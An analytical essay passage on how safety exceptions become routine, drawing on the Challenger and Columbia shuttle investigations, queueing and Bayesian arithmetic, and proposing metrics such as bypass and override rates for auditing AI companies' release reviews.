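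The best evidence comes from NASA's loss of two space shuttles, because official investigators questioned staff and published the staff's memos. But because investigators study disasters, these cases can show how exceptions build up before an accident, not how often they build up harmlessly.

### Delay is easier to see than avoided harm

If a safety review delays a chatbot's launch by three weeks, the product team knows which date it missed, the finance department can estimate the lost revenue, and everyone can see what a competitor released in the meantime. Any harm the review prevented never happens, so nobody can name the people it protected. When OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference, the downside was obvious at once, but nobody will find out what the model would have done.

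The bias is probably weaker when testers find a fault they can demonstrate, since a recording of a model deleting a customer's files is hard to ignore. It is stronger when testers are only vaguely uneasy, or when the review finds nothing and looks like wasted time.

NASA's managers were under this kind of pressure before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that schedule pressure and shrinking resources together gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger. They were trying to meet a launch date for a part of the International Space Station. NASA also proposed a programme of shuttle safety upgrades in 2000, then rejected or deferred nearly all of them, largely to save money. The board documented the pressure well but did not measure how much staff discounted harms they couldn't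 see, so that part of the explanation is plausible but not proven.

### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets are a clear example of exceptions becoming routine. A primary and a secondary rubber O-ring sealed each booster joint against hot gas. Despite the second ring, from December 1982 NASA classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Gas damaged the rings on several flights. After the coldest launch yet, in January 1985, the manufacturer, Thiokol, warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. It still called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable".

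That June, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the maximum they had calculated for a ring that sealed properly. The gas had also begun to erode the secondary ring.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded with a launch constraint on later flights. Under NASA's written definition, an open problem remained a constraint until staff had solved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight, including Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* counted six consecutive waivers before that flight.

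When the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said that staff had to "address the observations" at the review before each flight and show that the latest damage was within their "experience base". The constraint formally stopped launches, but it had become a requirement to discuss the problem before launching.

The waivers had some basis. Mulloy told the commission that an old leak test, at 100 pounds per square inch, could miss a bad primary ring because putty in the joint hid the leak. NASA had since doubled the pressure, which he believed solved the problem. But the experience base was a poor standard. Every flight that survived damage added to it, so damage that had alarmed the engineers in June could count as normal by December.

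Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out at the hearing that the nozzle joint's failure had discredited the engineers' calculations for it and so cast doubt on their similar calculations for the field joints, which connected the booster's segments. Mulloy had put no constraint on the field joints. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a field joint failed and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The six waivers therefore did not cover the joint that failed, but they are evidence of how NASA had come to treat damaged seals in general.

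The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal. They then judge the next, slightly larger departure against the new normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists "rule-following" among the cultural pressures she identified, along with production pressure and deference to hierarchy. Staff could follow the rules while departing from a standard because a waiver was an official procedure, and they held the reviews and signed the forms. An AI company could come to accept larger departures from its safety standards in the same way, without recording any of them as a bypass.

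Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly noticed the change while it was happening. In July 1985 he wrote to his vice-president that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while tests continued, and warned that the company could lose a flight. So normalisation may only need to affect the people who decide, even if others still see the risk.

### How much do twenty harmless skips prove?

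A run of good results is some evidence of safety, but people can easily overestimate how much. Suppose a company starts releasing a certain kind of update without review. It thinks the chance of serious harm from each release is either 0.1% or 2%, and considers the two equally likely. It then makes twenty such releases, and all of them are harmless.

If the true risk is 0.1%, the chance of twenty harmless releases is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. If it is 2%, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The good run was likely in either case, so it does little to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower figure is correct is now:

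(0.5 × 0.980) / (0.5 × 0.980 + 0.5 × 0.668) ≈ 0.59

The last column of the table averages the two possible risks, weighted by how likely each one now is.

| Harmless skips in a row | Confidence in the 0.1% figure | Estimated chance of harm from the next skip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 59% | 0.87% |
| 50 | 72% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.34% |
| 154 | 95% | 0.19% |

Twenty releases without harm barely lower the estimated risk, and the company would need 154 to be 95% confident in the lower figure. One harmful release would be much stronger evidence. If the twenty-first release caused harm, confidence in the lower figure would fall from 59% to about 7%.

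The starting odds and both risks are invented, and a company with good independent evidence of safety could reasonably start with more confidence. The calculation also assumes that the releases are alike and that staff would notice any harm, and neither assumption is safe for AI models. The twenty-first update may differ from the first twenty in a way that makes it more dangerous, and a model that helped someone plan an attack might look harmless for months.

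The shuttle's record was not far from the higher figure. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in 113 flights, or about 1.8%. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA's managers could therefore point to a long run of successes before it. But even if every flight carried a 1.8% risk of a fatal accident, or about one in 56, NASA had about a 65% chance of completing the first 24 without one.

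### Columbia and the exceptions nobody could count

Pieces of insulating foam had been falling off the space shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the vehicle for years. In 2002, a piece struck a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. Managers approved the next flight largely by restating their earlier assessments, and the chair of the mission management team later called that reasoning "lousy". The 2002 strike did not come up in the readiness review for Columbia's final flight.

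During Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam hit the left wing. A flight director emailed the crew to prepare them for reporters' questions. He assured them that NASA had "seen this same phenomenon on several other flights" and had no concern about their return. But this piece was about 400 times larger than the objects the engineers' damage model was designed for. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers refused to request them, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for requiring proof of danger when it should have required proof that the shuttle was safe.

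Besides accepting foam strikes, NASA had left many of its formal exceptions unreviewed for years. Its list of critical parts contained 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of the waivers, or at least 1,160, in ten years. It granted a waiver when it couldn't redesign or replace a part, so the total reflects the shuttle's design more than careless management. The missing reviews are worse, because parts age and new evidence arrives, so a judgement from 1992 might no longer have been right in 2003.

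Even a manager who wanted to check would have struggled. The board found that only the most expert users could use the waiver section of NASA's problem database effectively. The database also included foam strikes only if someone had declared them in-flight anomalies, so a search would have understated how often foam hit the shuttle.

Incomplete information had also been a problem with Challenger, seventeen years earlier. NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to the second-highest level of shuttle management. The Rogers Commission found that the top two levels apparently did not know about the booster constraint. Mulloy testified that everyone knew of the O-ring concern, but the commission found no mention of it in the readiness papers for Challenger's flight. Headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the damaged seals in August 1985, which advised that it was safe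 to keep flying. Some senior people had therefore heard about the problem without learning that the project manager had formally blocked launches because of it and then waived the block each time.

Exceptions can be common across an organisation even if each person rarely sees one. If twenty managers at an AI company each grant one exception a quarter, the company grants eighty a year, but each manager will remember only four and may well think of exceptions as unusual. OpenAI's directors had a similarly incomplete view when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance, because nobody had told them about the breach.

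Ride, who also sat on the Columbia board, saw "echoes" of Challenger in the second accident. The similarities are real, but the board's conclusions are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the report's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

### What happens when reviewers are almost fully booked

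Staff can also come to rely on the fast path without changing their minds about risk. Suppose a review team can handle an average of ten changes a week. Changes arrive at random times and join a single queue, and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest standard queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks, where *μ* is the average number of reviews the team can do in a week (here, ten) and *λ* is the average number of changes that arrive in a week.

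| Changes submitted per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |

Raising the number of submissions from 8 to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the process take four times as long. Reviewers still spend a tenth of a week on the average change, which spends the other 1.9 weeks waiting. The delay grows this much because a team with little spare time can't catch up after a busy few days.

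Now suppose that product teams will tolerate an average review time of one week and use the fast path whenever the full review would take longer. No more than nine changes a week will then go through full review, however many the company makes. If it makes 12, a quarter will take the fast path. At 18, half will, and at 36, three quarters will. The fast path becomes the normal route just because the company has grown without expanding its review team.

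Real queues are more complicated. If every review took the same time, the wait would be about half as long, though it would still rise steeply near full capacity. Reviewers can also work late or review the riskiest changes first. A bigger problem is that AI companies do not generally publish how long changes wait for review. OpenAI prefers evaluations that staff can run quickly, and says this is because it deploys more often. That fits the queueing explanation, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had found better tests.

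### Rasmussen and Snook on drift

Two other accounts of gradual failure add to Vaughan's. The better known is *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents. It describes daily work as moving within three boundaries: the point where the organisation goes broke, the point where the workload becomes more than staff can bear, and the limit of safe practice. Managers cut costs to stay clear of the first, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to stay clear of the second. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary.

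Staff notice costs and tiredness every day, but may not discover where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Rasmussen also explained why extra layers of protection can hide movement toward that boundary. If one layer weakens, the others usually still hold, so nothing visibly changes. At an AI company, testers might shorten their checks because they expect monitoring to catch any problems after release, while the monitoring team gets fewer staff because the models have already passed their tests.

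Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of a 1994 shootdown. That April, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Under the written plan, no aircraft was to enter the no-fly zone before fighters had searched it. In practice, Army helicopters regularly went in earlier. Their crews also used a different electronic identification code from the one the fighter pilots expected inside the zone. These habits had long worked well enough for the helicopter crews. The fighter pilots didn't know about them and assumed everyone was following the plan.

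Practical drift is this slow movement of each group's work away from the written procedure. In Snook's account, each group may be working sensibly by its own standards, and the danger appears when groups that have drifted apart suddenly depend on each other. Rasmussen's model instead attributes the danger to cost and effort, which push the whole operation towards an unsafe limit. Vaughan is mainly concerned with what people believe, and how they stop seeing a departure from procedure as a departure.

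Practical drift could also occur in AI development. For example, a training team might stop reporting small retraining runs because none has ever mattered, while the safety team reuses its last results whenever it has heard of no new training. Either habit might be harmless alone, but together they let a retrained model be released to the public with safety results from an older version.

All three accounts explain past accidents better than they predict new ones, because the boundary an organisation is drifting towards is hard to locate beforehand. Drift is also not inevitable. The monthly number of Firefox uplifts stayed fairly stable for two years, and US agencies' use of emergency rules fell again after the pandemic.

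### Launch dates, rivals and the volume of changes

At AI companies, the pressure is better documented than its effect on any particular exception. According to some testers, OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its May 2024 launch date. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned that month and complained that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Karnofsky described a different pressure at Anthropic, where a finding of dangerous capability could have slowed the whole company down.

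There is also good evidence that companies watch their competitors. Google drew up its plan for faster AI reviews after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI's framework contains a clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government to regulate AI to slow its development. In September, Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's proposal for AI companies to slow down together. People would have less reason to ask for this if they thought their company could easily slow down alone, although some may have thought that pausing alone would do little good.

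Commercial pressure can also affect promises that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The company had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) reports that Hitzig feared OpenAI was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her concern was about what the company might do later, not about a rule it had already broken.

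The volume of changes is a less certain cause. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, besides releasing new models, and any prompt, filter or tool can also change. This very likely strains reviewers. But without counts of changes and reviewers, outsiders can't tell whether volume has pushed AI companies towards their fast paths or whether automated tests have kept up.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

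The most detailed recent account of launch pressure from inside a company is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches before resigning.

According to The Indian Express, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He objected in particular to its reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. This can be a sensible way to find faults that laboratory tests would miss. But it works only if the faults are small enough to repair after release, and past success at repairing them is weak evidence that the faults of a much more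 capable model will be repairable too.

A former OpenAI safety employee called incidents like the attack on Hugging Face "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Financial Express. He thought critics needed to look deeper than particular rules or new laws, and wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also reports him saying that OpenAI's pace had made it next to impossible to change the company's thinking from within. Infobae reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that staff were stretched to their limits and that OpenAI kept training and deploying the models it was publicly warning about.

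OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety practices. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done so, pausing work on Astra in August and cancelling the GPT-6.1 Astra launch days before Robinson's essay appeared. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports both his criticism and these decisions.

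They are evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put the launch first. But both came within three months of the Hugging Face breach, which roughly fits Robinson's description of a company that reacts to problems. A better test would be whether OpenAI delays a profitable launch after a year without incidents.

Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked, and because he helped write the framework, he had no obvious reason to belittle it. His evidence is strongest on pace and workload, but it doesn't establish how often staff used a fast path or whether they skipped any required review. People who resign in protest also aren't representative of employees, though Robinson and Leike made similar complaints more than two years apart.

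### The dispute over safety staff at xAI

Former employees of xAI have made harsher claims. One told The Verge, a technology news site, that safety was a "dead org at xAI" and that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Another told The Verge that many people at xAI had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on explicit content and its lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former staff also said they were encouraged to "push to production" immediately, sometimes without the usual testing, according to CryptoRank. By February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Ba's farewell was friendly and is not evidence of a dispute.

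These reports all rely on the same few anonymous people, so they count as one piece of evidence rather than several. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made a related complaint under his own name in a lawsuit. He alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). The unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 make the claims easier to believe, but they don't prove that xAI's leaders encouraged staff to skip tests.

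Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". He answered the criticism about safety by arguing that "everyone's job is safety". He said that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without large independent safety departments.

When there is a separate safety department, other engineers can hand it their worries and then forget about them. The department can also be too weak to stop anything. NASA had safety staff before both shuttle accidents, and they didn't prevent either one.

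The shuttle investigators drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's extensive safety programme from the Apollo era had become ineffective by 1986, which weakened the checks on each flight. The Columbia board thought that safety experts with real authority would have tested whether foam could break the wing's leading edge. Both blamed weak safety staff, which is a reason to give such staff more power. The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX also leaves out their regulators, who can force a recall of unsafe cars and must license SpaceX's launches. xAI doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a new version of Grok. And if everyone at a company is responsible for safety but also has a launch date to meet, perhaps nobody has the job of asking for a delay.

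### When the rule is the problem

Some departures from the rules are sensible, so frequent exceptions are not always a sign of decay. Clinicians at the Norwegian hospital may have overridden the access rules because the rules didn't suit their work. A member of the Columbia board told Time in 2003 that many of the shuttle's waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

NASA's later experience partly supports this. After the accident, it spent two years reviewing every known violation of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements and cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. The original 6,000 covered more than the critical parts that the board counted. Since NASA could do without nine in ten, many had probably outlived their purpose, either because engineers could fix the fault or because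 the requirement was out of date. Managers could then keep track of the few hundred that remained, whereas before, the many harmless waivers had made the dangerous ones harder to find.

An AI company could easily create the same problem. Suppose its rules require a two-week review of any change to the filters that block dangerous requests. Every few days, users find a new way around the filters, and engineers rightly use the emergency exception to block it, because waiting would leave the gap open. After forty such emergencies, people are unlikely to look closely when an engineer uses the exception to loosen a filter because customers have complained about refusals.

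The rule is mostly at fault here, because it treats tightening a filter and loosening it as the same kind of change. Enforcing it more strictly would slow down repairs and make the product less safe. The company should give repairs their own fast path and keep the full review for changes that weaken protection.

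## Which measurements show that a gate is being bypassed?

The most direct measurement is the bypass rate, the share of high-impact changes that went into use without the required prior approval. To calculate it, a company compares what its systems ran with what its reviewers approved. The company also needs other measurements, because the bypass rate can be low even when reviews are hurried, waivers are routine, or nearly every change is labelled as minor.

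Chemical plants already have almost the same measure. They review modifications under a procedure called management of change, and CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from an American body that works to prevent chemical accidents, suggests tracking how often staff use it. If *R* changes went through the procedure and *B* changes bypassed it:

- Share that used the procedure = *R* / (*R* + *B*)
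- Bypass rate = *B* / (*R* + *B*)

Finding *B* is the hard part, because a change that bypassed the procedure leaves no paperwork in the procedure's own records. CCPS advises auditors to interview staff and to look in records kept for other reasons, such as maintenance work orders, project documents and changes to control-system programming.

### Matching deployments against approvals

An AI company has a good equivalent of those work orders. The systems that serve a model to users have to know which version to load, whether or not anyone approved it. The IIA's *IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends monitoring live systems for changes and reconciling those changes with approvals. For an AI company, this could work as follows:

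1. List every change that went live during the period, using the serving systems' own logs. Include model weights, system prompts, filters and tools, and versions that only staff could use.
2. Give each version a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from its contents. Altering one character of a system prompt produces a different code.
3. Look for an approval with the same fingerprint. An approval for "the March update" isn't enough, since the team may have retrained the model after getting it.
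4. Compare the time of the approval with the time the change went live, and check that the approver wasn't also the person who made the change.
5. Investigate every change that has no match. Some will be bypasses and others clerical errors.

The search for bypasses has to start from the deployments, because the approval files contain only changes that somebody submitted. An auditor who starts from those files will conclude that there are hardly any bypasses.

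Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, did this kind of matching on popular open-source packages. Their tool compared the code that users download with the code in the developers' repository, traced each changed line to the edit that introduced it, and looked for evidence that a second person had reviewed that edit. Of about 24,600 updates, 11.0% had all of their traceable changes reviewed, 52.5% had some reviewed and 36.5% had none reviewed.

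Even careful projects let some changes through without review. About a tenth of the updates that the tool could analyse were fairly large ones in which developers had reviewed more than 90% of the changes but not all of them. The unreviewed remainder was often configuration or documentation, or code that developers had reviewed in one branch of the project and then copied into another. AI companies should take both gaps seriously, because a system prompt can look like mere configuration and a filter that reviewers approved for one product may work badly in another.

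The tool also could not analyse 26% of the updates selected for the study, mostly because developers had not marked which edit a published version came from. A fifth of the rest contained files with no counterpart in the repository, often because software had generated them. A company that controls both sets of records should be able to match more changes, but some will remain unmatched. It should report how many, because leaving them out would mean calculating the bypass rate only from the best-kept records, which probably belong to the most careful teams.

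### An example with 200 changes

Suppose the logs show that 200 changes went live in a quarter, and that product teams had labelled 40 of them high-impact.

| What happened to the 40 high-impact changes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approved the change before use | 34 | 85% |
| Reviewers approved it afterwards | 4 | 10% |
| Nobody ever approved it | 2 | 5% |

The bypass rate is 5% (2/40) if the company counts late approvals separately and 15% (6/40) if it includes them. The higher figure fits the definition better because the rules required approval first. But an emergency exception may permit a later review, and if three of the four late approvals qualified for such an exception, the rate is 7.5% (3/40). A company that publishes only one of these percentages should therefore say which it is, and publishing the counts would be better.

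The bigger uncertainty is how many of the 160 changes that the teams labelled minor were really high-impact. Suppose an auditor who doesn't report to those teams checks 60 of them at random and finds that three, or 5%, were high-impact. At that rate, about eight of the 160 were mislabelled, and none of those eight had the full review. The company would then have made 48 high-impact changes rather than 40, and ten of them would never have been approved. The share never approved rises from 5% to 10/48, or 21%. Including late approvals, it is 14/48, or 29%.

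The estimate of eight is rough. Three errors in a sample of 60 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with three to 19 errors among the 160 minor changes, so the share never approved could be anywhere from 12% to 36%. Even 12% is more than twice the original figure. A small error rate among minor changes makes such a difference because there are four times as many of them.

### What each measurement misses

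| Measurement | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | High-impact changes that went live without the required prior approval ÷ all high-impact changes | Changes that staff wrongly labelled minor |
| Late-approval rate | High-impact changes approved only after going live ÷ all high-impact changes | Whether the delay was a permitted emergency, and whether the later review was serious |
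| Fast-path share | Changes that took the fast path ÷ all changes | Whether those changes qualified for it |
| Override rate | Launches that went ahead against reviewers' findings ÷ all findings against a launch | Objections that reviewers dropped or never made |
| Expired-waiver share | Waivers past their end date that teams still rely on ÷ all waivers in use | How serious each unmet requirement is |
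| Completion of after-the-fact reviews | Reviews finished by their due date ÷ reviews due | Whether anyone learned or fixed anything |
| Review time | Median time from submission to decision | How much of that time reviewers spent working |
| Final-checkpoint share | Releases with every required test run on the released version ÷ all releases | The quality of the tests, and later changes to prompts or filters |
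| Rejection or required-change rate | Reviews that ended in a rejection or a required change ÷ all completed reviews | Faults that teams fixed before submitting |

The choice of denominator matters most for overrides. Suppose reviewers examine 100 launches and object to five, and executives overrule four of those objections. The override rate is 4% of reviews but 80% of objections, and only the second figure shows whether objecting has any effect. Neither figure includes objections that never reach the executives, as reportedly happened with two Google reviewers' advice against launching Bard.

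An AI company needs to track how long its waivers last as well as how many it grants. A single forgotten waiver can leave a requirement unmet for a year, far longer than ten one-day waivers combined. The process industries have a similar problem when staff have to switch off interlocks, devices that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. Hexagon, which sells industrial software, recommends tracking how often staff do this and for how long. CCPS counts it as a near miss if a process goes wrong while an interlock is off, even if nothing escapes. It also suggests dividing the time a plant runs with safety-critical equipment in a failed state by its total running time. An AI company could similarly calculate the share of days on which a product ran under a waiver.

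Each safeguard also needs its own measure because the others can hide its failure, as Rasmussen warned. The National Academies made the same point in a review of safety at plants that destroy chemical weapons.

A median review time also includes time spent waiting. A two-week review may consist of thirteen days in a queue and an afternoon of reading, so the company should record reviewers' working time separately. It should also look at the quickest tenth of approvals, which the median doesn't show, because approvals without a real review would probably be among them. A quick approval isn't necessarily careless, though, since a small, urgent fix like those at Firefox may need only a quick look.

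Outsiders can partly work out the final-checkpoint share, because companies increasingly state in system cards which version they tested. Some cases would still be hard to count, such as Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, which counts as tested on the final version only if the unpublished evaluations that Gallagher mentions included every required test. The IIA proposes a simpler measure for ordinary IT changes, the percentage that reviewers approved without sufficient evidence of testing.

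The rejection rate should include required changes, because a good review often improves a submission without rejecting it. METR (2026) published two versions of its May review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. One assessed the text as METR received it, and the other covered the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. Nobody rejected the report, so this review would have appeared to have no effect if only rejections were counted.

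### Who counts as a reviewer

A recorded approval doesn't always mean that a second person looked at the change, and recent studies of code written by AI agents show how much this matters. On GitHub, developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the project.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter had also merged 77.5% of the accepted pull requests from AI agents, compared with 57.6% of those from people. A count of merged changes would treat all of these as approved. The paper does not treat self-merging as proof of poor oversight, but recommends that projects require a third party's approval.

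*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents often did all the reviewing on the rest, and only about 16% of all the pull requests had any recorded review by a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by a person is probably higher. A company can largely remove this doubt by requiring reviewers to record what they checked.

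The definition of a reviewer can reverse a finding. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is safer for a release gate, because someone who asked an AI model to rewrite a filter has an interest in the result and may share the model's misunderstanding of the task.

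Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. These were public projects, whose volunteers work under different pressures from staff at an AI company, but the figures are further evidence that skipping review doesn't always become more common.

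### How much a clean audit proves

Auditors often can't examine every release, and a small sample with no bypasses proves surprisingly little. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen releases contain no bypass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 releases, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. So a company that bypasses its gate on one release in seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing such an audit.

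| Randomly chosen releases, no bypass found | Highest bypass rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An approximation is 3/*n*, which assumes that auditors choose the releases at random and recognise any bypass they see. If the company chooses which files to show them, even 300 clean releases may prove very little.

If a company makes only 20 high-impact releases in a year and auditors check them all, the result is exact for that year, and the only uncertainty is how the company will behave next year. For a developer with few major releases, checking them all would therefore be better than sampling.

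Small numbers also make trends hard to read. Suppose a company makes 40 high-impact changes a quarter and each has a constant 5% chance of bypassing the gate. It will report no bypasses in about one in eight quarters, and four or more in about one in seven. A fall from four to zero may therefore look like a successful reform even when the chance of a bypass hasn't changed. Managers can learn more by investigating each bypass than by tracking the quarterly percentage. The IIA likewise advises organisations to investigate any gap between the number of IT changes authorised and the number made, because a single unauthorised change can do severe damage.

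### Comparing incidents on the fast path and the full route

A company can misjudge its fast path if it compares how often changes on each route cause incidents, because staff don't send changes to the two routes at random. In the invented figures below, the fast path carries mostly minor changes.

| Type of change | Fast path: incidents / changes | Full review: incidents / changes |
|---|---|---|
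| Minor | 10 / 1,000 (1.0%) | 1 / 200 (0.5%) |
| High-impact | 10 / 100 (10.0%) | 40 / 800 (5.0%) |
| All | 20 / 1,100 (1.8%) | 41 / 1,000 (4.1%) |

The fast path is twice as risky as full review for both minor and high-impact changes. It looks less than half as risky in the bottom row only because most of the dangerous changes went through full review. Comparing similar changes removes much of this error, provided that the changes are labelled correctly.

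Emergency changes are likely to bias the comparison the other way. Engineers make them when something is already broken, so they would probably cause more trouble than planned changes even if reviewers had examined them all in advance. Incident counts also depend on monitoring, so a team that skips review and also monitors its product less closely may look safer than it is.

Such figures are difficult to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, found that developers merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. It also found that the AI reviewers' comments were often too noisy to act on, which may have caused some contributors to give up. But people may also choose to review the more promising submissions and leave the rest to a tool, in which case part of the gap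 would exist however good the AI reviews were.

### When a measurement becomes a target

When managers demand a lower number, they may get it without any change in behaviour. SecAware's *Security metric #58* (2013) describes how IT staff under pressure to reduce emergency changes can call the same changes "urgent" or "obligatory" and push them through as before. Security may even get worse, because the renamed changes can escape the close review that emergencies receive. SecAware suggests defining each category explicitly and tracking the rate of every type of change, so that shifts between categories are visible.

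The earlier example is just as easy to manipulate. Signing the two missing approvals on the last day of the quarter would make them late instead of missing, and the 5% bypass rate would fall to zero. Relabelling all six problem changes as minor would leave 34 high-impact changes, all with prior approval, so even the stricter 15% rate would fall to zero. The only trace would be a drop in the share of changes labelled high-impact from 20% to 17%, and because that could easily be chance, an independent sample of the minor changes is so important.

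Auditors can check emergencies in the same way. The IIA recommends selecting a sample of emergency changes and verifying that each met the definition of an emergency and went through the proper controls. If the share of changes classed as emergencies is rising, staff may be abusing the exception, or the product may be breaking more often. An auditor could probably tell which by reading twenty of the files.

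Rewriting the rules can also lower the rate, because updates that no longer need review are no longer counted. Comparing two years' figures therefore requires knowing the rules for each year, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their rule changes are often incomplete.

For similar reasons, ranking companies by their bypass rates would be a mistake. CCPS considers such indicators too specific to each facility for benchmarking and intends them for internal use. An AI company that labels 40% of its changes high-impact and bypasses review for 5% of those may be much safer than one that labels 2% and reports no bypasses. The rate is more useful for tracking a single company over time, if its definitions stay the same.

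### What AI companies disclose

No leading AI company appears to publish a bypass rate, or the counts of high-impact changes, late approvals and waivers needed to calculate one. System cards describe individual releases, and companies sometimes disclose failures, but without totals outsiders cannot tell how common those failures are.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about departures from its own rules. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its scaling policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements.

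| What Anthropic did | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the deadline and extended the interval to six months |
| Replaced the test tasks for autonomy that the policy specified, without updating the policy | Resolved the ambiguity about whether it had to update the policy |
| Ran some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Began to track such gaps systematically |
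| Did not design the tests in one area to establish the required margin for a sixfold increase in scale | Noted in the new policy that its methods could not predict such margins confidently |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic said staff had used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques, which included asking a model to reason step by step and taking the best of several answers, were more serious because a test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

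The list is useful, but it doesn't give a failure rate because Anthropic did not say how many requirements it had checked. Four failures out of 20 would be much worse than four out of 400. Anthropic also acknowledged that it needed to improve how it tracked compliance, so there may have been failures it didn't know about. Because the interval is now longer, an evaluation finished after three months and three days would no longer count as late.

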